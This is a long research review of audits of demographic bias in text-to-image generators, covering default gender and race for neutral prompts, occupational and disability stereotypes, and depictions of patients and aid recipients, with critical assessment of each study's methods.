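Since 2022, researchers have measured the gender and race of the people that image models depict when a prompt specifies neither, but nearly every team has used its own prompts, models and labels. This makes it easier to show that a model is skewed than to tell whether models are improving.

### The first audits, 2022–2023

Early audits mostly tested Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations, then used CLIP to compare each face with photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race. By this measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% in the US workforce, and every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant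 was a woman.

The method sorted every face into one of three racial categories (white, Black and Asian), so faces that a viewer might see as Latino or Middle Eastern may have inflated the white share. That is unlikely to explain the results for cooks and chefs, though. In the United States, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but Stable Diffusion showed most chefs as white and most cooks as non-white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues argue that the model associates whiteness with prestige.

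Prompts for traits and objects produced similar patterns. "An attractive person" produced faces with pale skin, blue eyes or long straight hair, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark beards. Images without people also defaulted to one region. When the prompt was "a front door", 99% of the images were closer to the model's images of North American doors than to its images of Asian or African ones.

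In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested AI-generated images of 146 professions without labelling the people in them by gender or race. They first generated 2,040 images from prompts that varied gender and ethnicity, such as "a Black woman at work", and used software to sort them into 24 clusters of similar images. They then matched each profession image to the cluster it most resembled. About 40% matched a single cluster, which came mostly from prompts for white men.

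The table compares US labour statistics with the share of images in clusters associated with the words "woman" or "Black". These shares only approximate a headcount.

| Group and type of job | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, in jobs with a middling share of women | 47% | 32% | 23% | 6% |
| Women, in the jobs with the most women | 87% | 83% | 78% | 56% |
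| Black people, in the jobs with the most Black workers | 22% | 17% | 16% | 5% |

All three models matched the gender makeup of the workforce more closely in jobs dominated by women than in mixed jobs, where they showed far too many men. Stable Diffusion 2 also had a stronger gender skew than the version it replaced.

Few early audits used a prompt that specified no job or trait. For *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) generated 50 images of a "person" with DALL·E 2 and 50 with the first version of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 70% of the people in the DALL·E 2 images, while women made up 66% of those in the Stable Diffusion images. At least 70% of the people in each set were white. The sampling margin is about 13 percentage points, so both models were skewed, but the size of the skew is uncertain.

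Naik and Nushi also tested occupations and personality traits. DALL·E 2's images showed no Black people for 72% of occupations, compared with 37% for Stable Diffusion. Every person DALL·E 2 generated for "intelligent" or "rational" was a man. Women appeared at least as often as men for "sensitive" and "affectionate".

In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used CLIP to measure how similar the sets of images were, with scores nearer 1 meaning more alike. Images of "a person" scored 0.64 against images of "a man", 0.59 against "a woman" and 0.41 against "a person of nonbinary gender". The difference between the first two is small, and the scores don't measure what share of the people were men. Differences by country were much larger. "A person" scored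 0.77 against "a person from the USA" but only 0.31 against "a person from Papua New Guinea".

Ghosh and Caliskan discovered the sexualised images by accident. Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaces explicit pictures with black squares, and these appeared often when prompts asked for women from Latin America. The researchers then ran the images through a detector of sexual content. The average score was 0.77 for images of women from Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia, 0.62 for Mexico, 0.39 for India, 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for the United Kingdom. Images of "a man" averaged 0.04. Most pictures of American and European women were headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips.

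The evidence of sexualisation is strongest for women from Latin America. Ghosh and Caliskan describe the pattern as the sexualisation of women of colour, but women from Ethiopia and Japan had the lowest scores in their published table, at 0.14 and 0.13, and women from Egypt scored 0.28, also below women from the United States.

The exact values are also doubtful. The detector gives each image a probability for each of five categories, and these should add up to 1. But the averages for Colombian women are 0.73 for "sexy" and 0.51 for "neutral", which already total 1.24. The safety filter had also blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, probably the most explicit ones, so the detector never scored them. The ranking is more credible than the numbers because it broadly matches what the researchers saw in the pictures.

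### Two commercial models in January 2026

Balestri's audit is a more recent and much larger test of bare prompts. It tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Each model produced 400 images for each of four prompts, or 1,600 in total. The audit does not cover ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, which OpenAI has since released.

The two models had opposite gender defaults. Face-analysis software classified 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images as women and 70.6% of those in GPT's as men. Across all 3,200 images, 61.5% of the people were classified as women, but this combined figure hides the difference between the models.

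| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT | Average Monk skin tone, Gemini | Average Monk skin tone, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% | 4.16 | 3.50 |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% | 5.14 | 3.52 |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% | 4.46 | 3.85 |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% | 4.49 | 3.42 |

The gender of the people GPT showed depended heavily on the prompt's wording. "A human being" produced almost only men, but "someone" produced nearly three women for every man. With 400 images per prompt, the margin of error is under 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the reversal. An auditor who used only one of these phrases could have concluded either that GPT almost never shows women or that it favours them. The overall figure of 70.6% men averages four very different results, and other equally neutral phrases could have given a different figure.

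Balestri suggests that GPT associates "someone" with women, and that Gemini's skew may come from an attempt to correct an older bias towards men. An outside audit cannot test either idea.

Race hardly varied by comparison. The software labelled 96.9% of the people in GPT's images and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white, and white people were the majority for all four prompts. It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. In GPT's images, it labelled 38 people as Black and 6 as Asian, but none as Middle Eastern. The people in both models' images also tended to be young adults, with an average age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

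The two models differed much more clearly in skin tone. Balestri first corrected each image for coloured lighting, using the background as a guide. Software then excluded the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, found the main colours of the remaining skin, and matched them to the nearest shade on three scales. On the ten-point Monk scale, Gemini's average skin tone was darker for every prompt. On the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, about 92% of GPT's images fell into the two lightest types, compared with 55% of Gemini's. About 15% of Gemini's images fell into types IV to VI, the darker half of the scale, compared with about 0.3% of GPT's, or four images out of 1,600.

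These figures conflict with the race labels. The software labelled 38 of GPT's people as Black, but only four of GPT's images had a skin tone of type IV or darker, so at least 34 of those people must have had measured skin of type III or lighter. Gemini had the opposite mismatch, with about 33 images in the two darkest types and nobody labelled Black. Either many of these labels are wrong, or the colour correction changed the skin tones, or the software relied on features other than skin. A few dozen errors would not overturn the large white majority, but the counts for the smaller groups are unreliable.

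Make-up may explain some of the gap in measured skin tone between the two models, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Balestri noticed that both models often gave women blush and warm-toned cosmetics, which make skin measure as darker, and Gemini drew far more women than GPT. However, "someone", the only prompt for which GPT drew mostly women, had GPT's lightest average on the Monk scale.

### Everyday activities and medical jobs

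Many requests to an image generator say what the person is doing. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models, two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 or 3.5, on 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs. Each model generated 200 images per prompt. Software then discarded images with no person, no clear gender, or both men and women, leaving about 2.29 million. The study does not cover race.

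Most of these images showed men, and women were the majority mainly where the subject was stereotypically feminine. The table gives averages across the five models.

| Subject of the prompts | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Nursing jobs | 96% |
| Looking after a baby | 88% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Washing dishes | 66% |
| Regular work | 34% |
| Making or worrying about money | 24% |
| Car maintenance | 8% |
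| Construction jobs | 1% |

Occupations gave the most extreme results, as Lyu and colleagues also found, and most produced images of almost only men. Results for objects were much more moderate, and the share of women was usually around 40%.

A few exceptions to the usual pattern show that the models did not simply copy either the workforce or familiar stereotypes. Women are about 40% of US dentists, but three of the five models drew mostly women as dentists. Images of people with musical instruments showed mostly men, even for instruments that people tend to associate with women.

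Girrbach and colleagues also varied the opening of each prompt, using "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". The choice made no significant difference to the gender balance, unlike in GPT Image 1.5. One possible reason is that the models already associate phrases such as "mowing the lawn" with a gender, so the opening words have less influence. GPT Image 1.5 may also be more sensitive to wording than these open models.

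Model size did not help noticeably. The larger models had different biases from the smaller ones, but not clearly weaker ones.

In *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) used DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6, Leonardo AI and Gemini to generate images of staff in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, from trainees to heads of department. The images date from July and August 2025, though the journal published the audit on 31 August 2026. Each model produced 100 single portraits for each of ten roles, and the audit also included 400 group pictures. Two anaesthetists labelled everyone pictured and agreed more than 95% of the time.

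On average, 68.5% of the staff were men and 68% were "Caucasian", the audit's term. Only 2.9% had dark skin. People over 60 appeared only occasionally, mostly as department heads. The audit gives no workforce figures for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models exaggerated the real proportions.

The proportion of women in individual roles differed sharply between models. Women made up 95% of the anaesthesia technicians generated by Leonardo and 14% of those generated by DALL·E 3. Beldagli and colleagues report that leadership roles consistently had the highest proportions of men, but their figures for single portraits include an exception.

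| Model | Women among heads of department | Women in the other seven roles |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 6% | 13% |
| Gemini | 43% | 24% |
| Leonardo AI | 24% | 49% |
| Midjourney v6 | 25% | 52% |

Three models drew women about half as often for leaders as for other staff, while Gemini drew women more often for leaders. Google could have adjusted Gemini to show more women in senior jobs, but the audit has no evidence about the cause.

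When the prompt asked for ten people at once, the models differed less, and Midjourney came close to an even split of men and women. Light skin was still the most common in every role.

### Whether gender skew has eased more than racial skew

The best available comparison over time uses versions of the prompt "a person". *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) adds a result from 10,000 images generated with Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023. For the two 2026 models, the table gives gender only for "a person" and race for all four of Balestri's prompts.

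| Model | Images of "a person" | Majority gender | White | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | 50 | 70% men | at least 70% | Human raters |
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | 50 | 66% women | at least 70% | Human raters |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 10,000 | 65% men | 47% | Classifier built for the study |
| GPT Image 1.5 (January 2026) | 400 | 64% men | 97% | DeepFace software |
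| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (January 2026) | 400 | 99% women | 96% | DeepFace software |

The gender figures do not show a general improvement. The results for OpenAI's two models are too close to tell apart because the sample for DALL·E 2 is small. The most lopsided result in the table comes from one of the newest models, though it skews towards women.

The newest models produce the highest shares of white people. This could reflect worsening racial skew or differences in labeling, since the labels came from different sources, and software and human raters may distinguish between white and Latino people differently. OpenAI had also announced a technique in July 2022 for diversifying the people in DALL·E 2's images, so the older figure may not show what that model would have produced without it.

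Stable Diffusion XL is the exception on race, since 33% of the people it generated were Black. Its default was more mixed, but it still stereotyped people by role. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 images for each of 32 professions and found that white people were the largest group in 21 of the 25 professions they present in detail. Black people were the largest group among cleaners and security guards, and the prompt "a terrorist" never produced a white person.

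These results give no good reason to think that gender skew has eased more than racial skew. Gender defaults seem less stable, since they reverse between models and, in GPT's case, between two near-synonyms. The white default in the recent commercial models has persisted across prompts. A firmer answer would require testing old and new models with the same prompts and labels.

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied one method to 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They conclude that general-purpose foundation models are becoming less biased, while models tuned for art and animation are becoming more so. But they did not measure gender or race. They generated three images for each of 100 random objects and checked whether the requested object appeared, what else appeared, and how varied the extra objects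 were. If a model adds a tree to a picture of an apple, that counts as a form of bias.

Progress was uneven even by these measures. The score for missing or unrequested objects, where lower is better, fell from 0.56 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.49 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but the newer model scored slightly worse for variety. A model could improve on all three measures and still generate a white man whenever a user asks for a person.

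### Sameness within racial groups

AlDahoul and colleagues measured how similar each face was to the others in its group, using 1,000 Stable Diffusion XL images for each of six racial groups. White faces were the most varied. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for Latino faces. In a small sample the researchers inspected, every Middle Eastern man had a beard and brown skin, and the women appeared to be wearing traditional dress.

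The team compared the faces using numbers from its own race classifier, which may affect the ranking. A classifier trained to tell races apart tends to give similar numbers to faces from the same group, so a group it recognises easily could seem more uniform than it would to a human viewer. This problem does not affect the comparison between Stable Diffusion XL and a version the team trained further on varied photographs, because the team used the same classifier for both. The average similarity of Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41 in the retrained model, so much of the sameness was avoidable.

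Two other studies support the general finding. Ghosh and Caliskan measured how much Stable Diffusion 2.1's images for a single prompt varied. The variance was between 0.10 and 0.12 for people from countries such as the United States, Germany and Australia, but below 0.01 for people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Mucher and colleagues, using newer models and a different measure, found the least variety in images of people labelled Black. The most uniform group therefore depends on the model and the method, but all three studies found less variety in groups outside the white or Western default.

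### How the images affect viewers

In four preregistered experiments with US participants, AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether skewed images change what people believe. Participants looked at six generated faces, either a skewed set or a varied one, answered questions about each face, and then estimated a real-world percentage. The researchers told some participants that the images came from AI and others that an artist had made them. For each question, a separate group of 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any images.

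| Question | Skewed images | Varied images |
|---|---|---|
| What share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists are white? | All white | One person from each of six racial groups |
| What share of US accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors are men? | All men | Half men, half women |
| What share of Middle Eastern men have beards? | All bearded | Varied facial hair |
| What share of Middle Eastern women wear head coverings? | All covered | Half covered |

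Compared with seeing no images, seeing the varied images lowered participants' estimates on all four questions, and seeing the skewed images raised them on three. The skewed images did not significantly change estimates on the question about white workers, possibly because participants already expected most people in those jobs to be white and learned little from seeing six more white faces.

The experiments show that viewing a handful of generated faces can change a belief about a real group, at least briefly. Participants gave their estimates straight after viewing the images, so the experiments do not show how long the change lasts. The preliminary questions may also have strengthened the effect, because someone who has just described the facial hair of six bearded men is likely to have beards in mind when estimating how common they are. AlDahoul and colleagues treat a lower estimate as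 less biased, although it is not necessarily more accurate. They also did not test whether viewing the images would change how participants treat people.

Telling participants that the images came from AI made no significant difference. The researchers chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit from labelling. But the result does not support the idea that an "AI-generated" label is enough to stop skewed images from influencing people.

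## Who is shown as poor, ill, disabled or in need of help

An image generator that draws people as white when the prompt doesn't specify race may not do so for a person in need. In a large test with prompts about patients, Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, showed mostly white people. When other researchers asked it for patients with HIV, it showed almost only Black people. The evidence on vulnerability varies more in quality than the evidence on jobs. Some studies coded thousands of pictures, while others rely on a few striking images that researchers chose to publish.

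### Trying to reverse the white saviour

Aid campaigns have long used photographs of a white doctor or volunteer among poor Black children, a pattern critics call the "white saviour". In 2023, Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens, who study global health images, tried to make Midjourney reverse this pattern. According to Oxford's Ethox Centre, they prompted version 5.1 for images of Black African doctors or traditional healers giving medicine, vaccines or care to sick white children.

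*AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white kids*, a 2023 NPR report published by Michigan Public, describes more than 350 AI-generated images of doctors with children. The children were almost always Black, although the prompts asked for white children, and about 22 of the doctors were white. Among 152 images of traditional healers, 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints, and only one showed a Black healer with a white child. Prompts such as "HIV patient receiving care" produced images of 150 patients, 148 of whom were Black.

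Only about 6% of the doctor images showed white doctors, so Midjourney usually depicted the doctor's race correctly but not the children's. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of bias in who is shown suffering than in who is shown helping.

Part of the failure may occur because image models often attach a description to the wrong person. Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and white suffering children separately, so when asked for both together, it may have applied "Black" to the children too. Asking for white doctors with Black children would help to test this, because a model that only mixes up descriptions should fail at that pairing too. Such mix-ups cannot explain the HIV result, because that prompt describes only one person and gives no race. About two-thirds of people with HIV live in Africa, so it is realistic for most of the images to show Black people, but not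 99% of them.

Alenichev told NPR that he had not designed a rigorous study, and the figure of 22 white doctors is his estimate. The team also kept changing its prompts to find one that worked. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but a skew as large as 148 to 2 is clear even without careful sampling.

The team's later commentary in *BMJ Global Health*, *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024), relies on selected examples instead. It discusses two Midjourney images made from the prompt "doctors help children in Africa". One is a white-saviour scene, and the other shows an elephant as the doctor, watching over a group of children. The commentary connects both to older pictures of Africa as a place of either misery or wildlife. One of its examples is a 2014 tweet in which Delta Air Lines used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes. Two images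 can show that a model produces such scenes, but not how often. The link to older pictures is plausible but unproven, because Midjourney does not disclose its training data.

A much newer model showed the same pattern. In December 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator, almost always produced an image of a white woman surrounded by Black children when given the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". Some of the women wore the logos of real charities, which the prompt had not mentioned. Google replied that some prompts can challenge its tools' guardrails and that it was committed to improving its safeguards. Because the newspaper ran the prompt repeatedly, its report is better evidence than a single picture, but it is weaker than an audit that systematically codes images.

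These images could combine two separate defaults. In Balestri's audit a month later, a related Google model drew white women for most prompts about an unspecified person. If Nano Banana Pro shares that default, "volunteer" would produce a white woman and "Africa" would produce Black children, even if the model had never learned the white-saviour scene as a whole. The charity logos suggest that it also learned from aid photographs.

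### Synthetic poverty images on stock sites and in campaigns

Aid organisations and stock-photo sites already distribute AI-generated images of extreme poverty. Down (2025), in the *Guardian* article *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*, found dozens on sites such as Adobe Stock and Freepik. Adobe sold a licence for about £60 for one captioned "Caucasian white volunteer provides medical consultation to young black children in African village". The captions indicate that some sellers had named the racial roles themselves, so a model's defaults cannot explain all of these images.

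Alenichev collected more than 100 AI-generated images of extreme poverty that individuals or charities used in campaigns against hunger or sexual violence. They include children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. In *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) call the trend "poverty porn 2.0". Alenichev looked for images of this type, so his collection can't show what share of aid images they make up.

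The University of East Anglia report *Artificial Authenticity* analysed 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization (WHO). Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, ahead of the environment with 35 and human rights with 32. Nearly 70% of the images were designed to look like photographs. These figures do not show whether the people in need were disproportionately Black.

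Charities have reasons beyond cost for using synthetic people. WHO confirmed to NPR that it had used Midjourney for an anti-tobacco image of a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". WHO said synthetic images avoided exposing real children to tobacco products or stigmatising them as starving. Plan International gave a similar reason for using AI in a 2023 video against child marriage, which included a generated girl with a black eye. By 2025 the charity was advising staff against using AI to depict individual children.

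Using a synthetic image protects the person who would otherwise have been photographed, but it does not protect the group from representational harm, because a viewer can form the same belief about African children from a synthetic child as from a real one. Labelling does not obviously prevent this either, since the picture still shows the stereotype even when buyers and viewers know the child is not real. The East Anglia report found that 85% of the images had suitable AI captions, and Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, notes that the stock sites also label theirs clearly.

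Public reactions suggest the images may not serve the charities well. Of the more than 400 comments in the East Anglia study, 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of using AI and 122 were about the quality of the images. Only 80 discussed the humanitarian cause. Some commenters welcomed AI as a way to spare vulnerable people from being photographed.

### Patients with named diseases

*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the largest count of generated patients, found a skew in the opposite direction. It used four generators to produce 9,060 images from the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with" followed by one of 29 diseases. Fourteen of the diseases mainly affect a particular age group, sex or part of the world, and the other 15, such as HIV, schizophrenia and obesity, carry a stigma.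 Two raters labelled each image independently, and a third joined them if they disagreed. Agreement was high for sex (a kappa of 0.96) and race (0.90).

The table compares the images with pooled data on real patients, except for weight, where the reference is the general population.

| | Adobe Firefly | Bing Image Generator | Meta Imagine | Midjourney | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 87% | 68% | 28% | 78% | 20% |
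| Men | 49% | 55% | 48% | 42% | 52% |
| Normal weight | 96% | 88% | 93% | 93% | 63% |
| Overweight | 3% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 32% |

Three of the four generators showed white patients at more than three times their real share. That share is for patients worldwide, and the gap would be much smaller if the images were compared with patients in the United States alone. The weight figures are less reliable than the others because the raters had to judge weight from faces.

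Adobe's images of pyloric stenosis, a narrowing of the stomach's outlet in infants, overrepresented white patients, mostly in place of Asian patients. According to the data that Wiegand and colleagues used, 39% of people with the condition are Asian and 36% are white, but Adobe's images were 8% Asian and 79% white. The total variation distance between the two racial distributions is 0.43.

The even split between men and women also hid serious errors. Adobe's and Meta's image generators showed women with prostate cancer and men with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Wiegand and colleagues suspect, but could not check, that the companies had added code to balance the sexes.

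The paper found no substantial over-representation of non-white people in images of patients with the 15 stigmatised diseases. In the images from Adobe, Meta and Midjourney, white patients were also more likely than others to look sad, anxious or in pain. Aid images, in which the suffering person is usually Black, would lead one to expect the opposite. The paper suggests, with caution, that the difference might reflect greater empathy towards white patients.

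### Why both results can be true

Wiegand and colleagues measured who appears when a prompt names a disease but no place or income, while Alenichev's team mostly used prompts that named Africa, poverty or both. A model can default to white people for "patient" and have a different default for "poor child in Africa", probably because web pictures captioned with those words show different people.

The HIV results are harder to reconcile because both teams used Midjourney, but averaging could explain the difference. Only 80 of the 1,200 images that Midjourney made of stigmatised diseases were for HIV. Even if all 80 had shown Black patients, the Black share of the whole set would have risen by less than 7 percentage points, so pooling the results could hide a skew as strong as Alenichev's. Adobe's guidelines blocked HIV images, so the 87% white share among its images excludes HIV patients.

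The comparison between the teams is imperfect because they used Midjourney at different times, and a close-up of a face leaves out the clinic or village that might influence who appears. A better test would use one generator and vary the disease, the country and the person's wealth separately. This would show whether the word "HIV" is enough to change the patient's race, or whether the wording and setting matter more.

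Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, asked Midjourney for an elegant African man on a fashion runway. He told NPR that it gave him "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people", and that he got the stylish older Africans he wanted only after uploading about 40 photographs as examples. This is one user's account, without a count of the images, but it suggests that the word "African" can be enough to produce images of poverty. It also tests the association in the other direction, since his prompt named the group and not the condition.

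The two skews cause different harms. Showing patients as white by default in a medical textbook leaves out many of the people who have the disease, while charity appeals that show people in need as Black by default present one group as the natural recipients of help.

### Cancer patients and cancer survivors

Changing one word in a prompt can alter how ill the person in the image looks. The US National Cancer Institute counts everyone with a cancer diagnosis as a survivor, including people still in treatment, so "cancer survivor" and "cancer patient" can describe the same person. For *What does an AI-generated "cancer survivor" look like?*, Senft Everson, Gaysynsky and colleagues (2025) used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to generate 80 images for each phrase. Pairs of coders labelled the images without knowing which prompt or model had produced them.

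| Perceived feature | "Cancer survivor" | "Cancer patient" |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80% | 91% |
| Feminine | 80% | 83% |
| Young adult | 51% | 19% |
| Positive mood | 69% | 31% |
| Healthy appearance | 80% | 21% |
| In bed | 0% | 29% |
| Head scarf | 51% | 63% |
| Cancer ribbon | 35% | 10% |

With 80 images per phrase, the sampling margin is up to 11 percentage points, and the differences in age, mood and health are far larger. The racial difference is less certain because it comes from 11 non-white survivors and 2 non-white patients, and the race of a few people in each set is unclear.

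Both phrases produced mostly white women, although cancer affects both sexes and many types are more common among older people and racial minorities. Pink, the colour of breast-cancer campaigns, was prominent in 64% of the survivor images, including some of men, although the prompt named no type of cancer. The coders also noticed that every survivor was thin and that many had flawless skin and make-up. They had not planned to code body size, so the study did not formally count this.

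*Visualizing cancer and survivorship with generative AI?* (2025) tested prompts about breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The people shown were mostly white and female, and few images showed hospital settings unless the prompt asked for them.

Cheerful images may reduce the stigma of cancer, but Senft Everson and colleagues worry that people who are still ill or have a poor prognosis will feel excluded. An image of a healthy-looking survivor would pass an audit only for demeaning portrayals. The bias is visible only across the whole set, where hardly anyone looks sick or is in a medical setting.

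### Disabled people

Earlier studies found that image models mostly depicted disabled people as elderly, sad-looking wheelchair users. Two papers from 2026 test parts of that description with larger samples and find that the mood of the images varies more than the presence of a wheelchair.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, asked which disability a model draws when the prompt does not name one. They used Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 to generate 100 images each of "a person with a disability". They then used CLIP to score how similar these were to images of people who were blind, deaf or had a mobility impairment, with a score of 1 meaning that CLIP represented two images identically.

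| Compared with | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blindness | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deafness | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In both models, images of a disabled person with no disability specified most resembled images of someone with a mobility impairment, and this tendency was stronger in Stable Diffusion XL. The scores measure how similar the images are and don't count how many show a wheelchair, so similar lighting or backgrounds could also raise them.

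A second experiment compared the mood of images of people with physical and sensory disabilities with that of images of people with depression, bipolar disorder or an anxiety disorder. Software described the overall mood as negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion XL's images of mental disorders, but in only 34% of its images of physical and sensory disabilities. For DALL·E 3, the figures were 88% and 63%. Human raters who saw one image of each kind chose the mental disorder image as more negative in 46 of 48 judgements for Stable Diffusion XL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. There were only three raters, and none was disabled.

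Tian and colleagues object that the images exaggerated the sadness of people with mental disorders, often showing them alone in dark rooms, though some sadness is to be expected in a picture of depression. The software used to rate the images missed much of this. It rated Stable Diffusion XL's images of mental disorders as more negative than DALL·E 3's, but human raters chose DALL·E 3's as more negative in 66 of 93 judgements, probably because they noticed posture and setting as well as the face.

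The paper also suggests that DALL·E 3's safeguards widened the gap between mental and physical disabilities, but its data don't support this. By the software's ratings, the gap was 25 percentage points in DALL·E 3 and 65 in Stable Diffusion XL. The human raters' choices were also slightly less one-sided for DALL·E 3.

Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) examined equipment, gender and race, which Tian and colleagues did not, in a much larger study, *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*. For their test, INCLUDE-BENCH, 17 models each generated 20 images for each of 352 prompts, a total of 119,680 images. The prompts describe people as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute, or mention no disability. Some add an activity or a place, such as reading a book or visiting a museum.

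Software cropped each image to the main person, sorted the results into ten clusters of similar pictures and wrote captions for them. "Wheelchair" was a common caption word in two clusters. The published shares imply that these two clusters contain about 81% of the images of mobility-impaired people and 73% of those of "disabled" people. These figures only roughly indicate how many images show a wheelchair, because some pictures in the clusters may not. In the United States, cognitive disabilities are more common than mobility impairments (13.8% of adults versus 12.2%), and many people with a mobility impairment do not use a wheelchair. Jung and colleagues found that older versions of Stable Diffusion also showed too many wheelchair users.

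About a third of the images of blind people fell into a cluster whose captions often mentioned blindfolds. Blind people don't generally wear blindfolds, though a sighted person might use one to act out being blind. Images of deaf people and others with sensory impairments often emphasised hands and gestures.

The two wheelchair clusters also differed by gender. One mostly showed elderly men with neutral expressions, often in parks, museums or other public places. The other mostly showed elderly women, often smiling, and many of its prompts were about home life or social activities. The smiling women do not fit the older finding that disabled people are shown as sad.

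Lichtenberg and colleagues measured the effect on age, gender and race by comparing each group's frequency with and without a disability in the prompt:

ratio = frequency with the disability ÷ frequency without it

A ratio of 1 means that mentioning the disability made no difference. The table gives the ratios for four of the most common combinations.

| Person shown | Mobility impaired | Disabled | Blind | Deaf |
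|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older white woman | 19.6 | 11.4 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Older white man | 9.4 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Older Asian man | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Young white woman | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A group with a large ratio can still be a minority of the images if its starting share is small. If older white women made up 0.5% of the images without a disability, a ratio of 19.6 would mean they made up about 10% of the images with one.

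Lichtenberg and colleagues conclude that the models under-represent younger and non-white disabled people. Their evidence is stronger for age than for race, because mentioning a disability in the prompt also made older Asian men more common and made young white people less common. Race still seems to matter among older people, since the ratios were higher for white men than for Asian men. The models associated disability with old age and often with whiteness, whereas in aid images they associate African poverty with Black children.

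The paper also scored the images for warmth and competence, two qualities that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. It used CLIP to compare each image with words such as "friendly" and "confident". Images of disabled and mobility-impaired people scored lower on both qualities than images of people with no stated disability. Surveys usually find that people see disabled people as warm but less competent, so the images match the stereotype on competence but not on warmth. Adding an activity raised the competence scores, which suggests that a default portrait leaves out what disabled people do.

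These scores depend on CLIP's associations, and software supplied the labels for age, gender and race. No disabled people judged the images. The benchmark also leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities, the most common type in the United States, because they have few visible signs. The wheelchair finding is more reliable than the warmth scores because a wheelchair is easier to recognise than warmth.

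### Aid photography or the software

Some people in global health argue that blaming AI for racist aid images lets aid organisations off too lightly. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* (Sadki, 2026) reports on a panel where Sadki, who leads an AI programme at the Geneva Learning Foundation, discussed this with Alenichev. Sadki, who wrote in another post that "Artificial intelligence is not the problem", said that AI had not created the demand for stereotypes but had made it cheaper to meet. He argued that an organisation with colonial habits would get the same picture from an expensive photographer as from a $50-a-month subscription.

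Published photographs support part of this argument. *The Use of Imagery in Global Health* (2022) found imbalances of race, geography and gender in the pictures used in reports on infectious disease. According to NPR, the study covered about 1,000 photographs from the World Bank and other organisations, some of which showed vulnerable-looking Black children or African people out of context. According to *Equitable imagery in global health* (2026), people in poorer countries are often shown as passive recipients of aid.

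Alenichev told the panel that human photographers have long worked like image generators, because aid organisations give them written briefs for familiar scenes of suffering. He also criticised large charities that now refuse to use AI on ethical grounds, because their old photographs "polluted the datasets" that smaller organisations have to rely on. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, says in Down's article that his company can do little if customers want such images. Abela has a commercial interest in that view, but buyers do decide which pictures a charity publishes.

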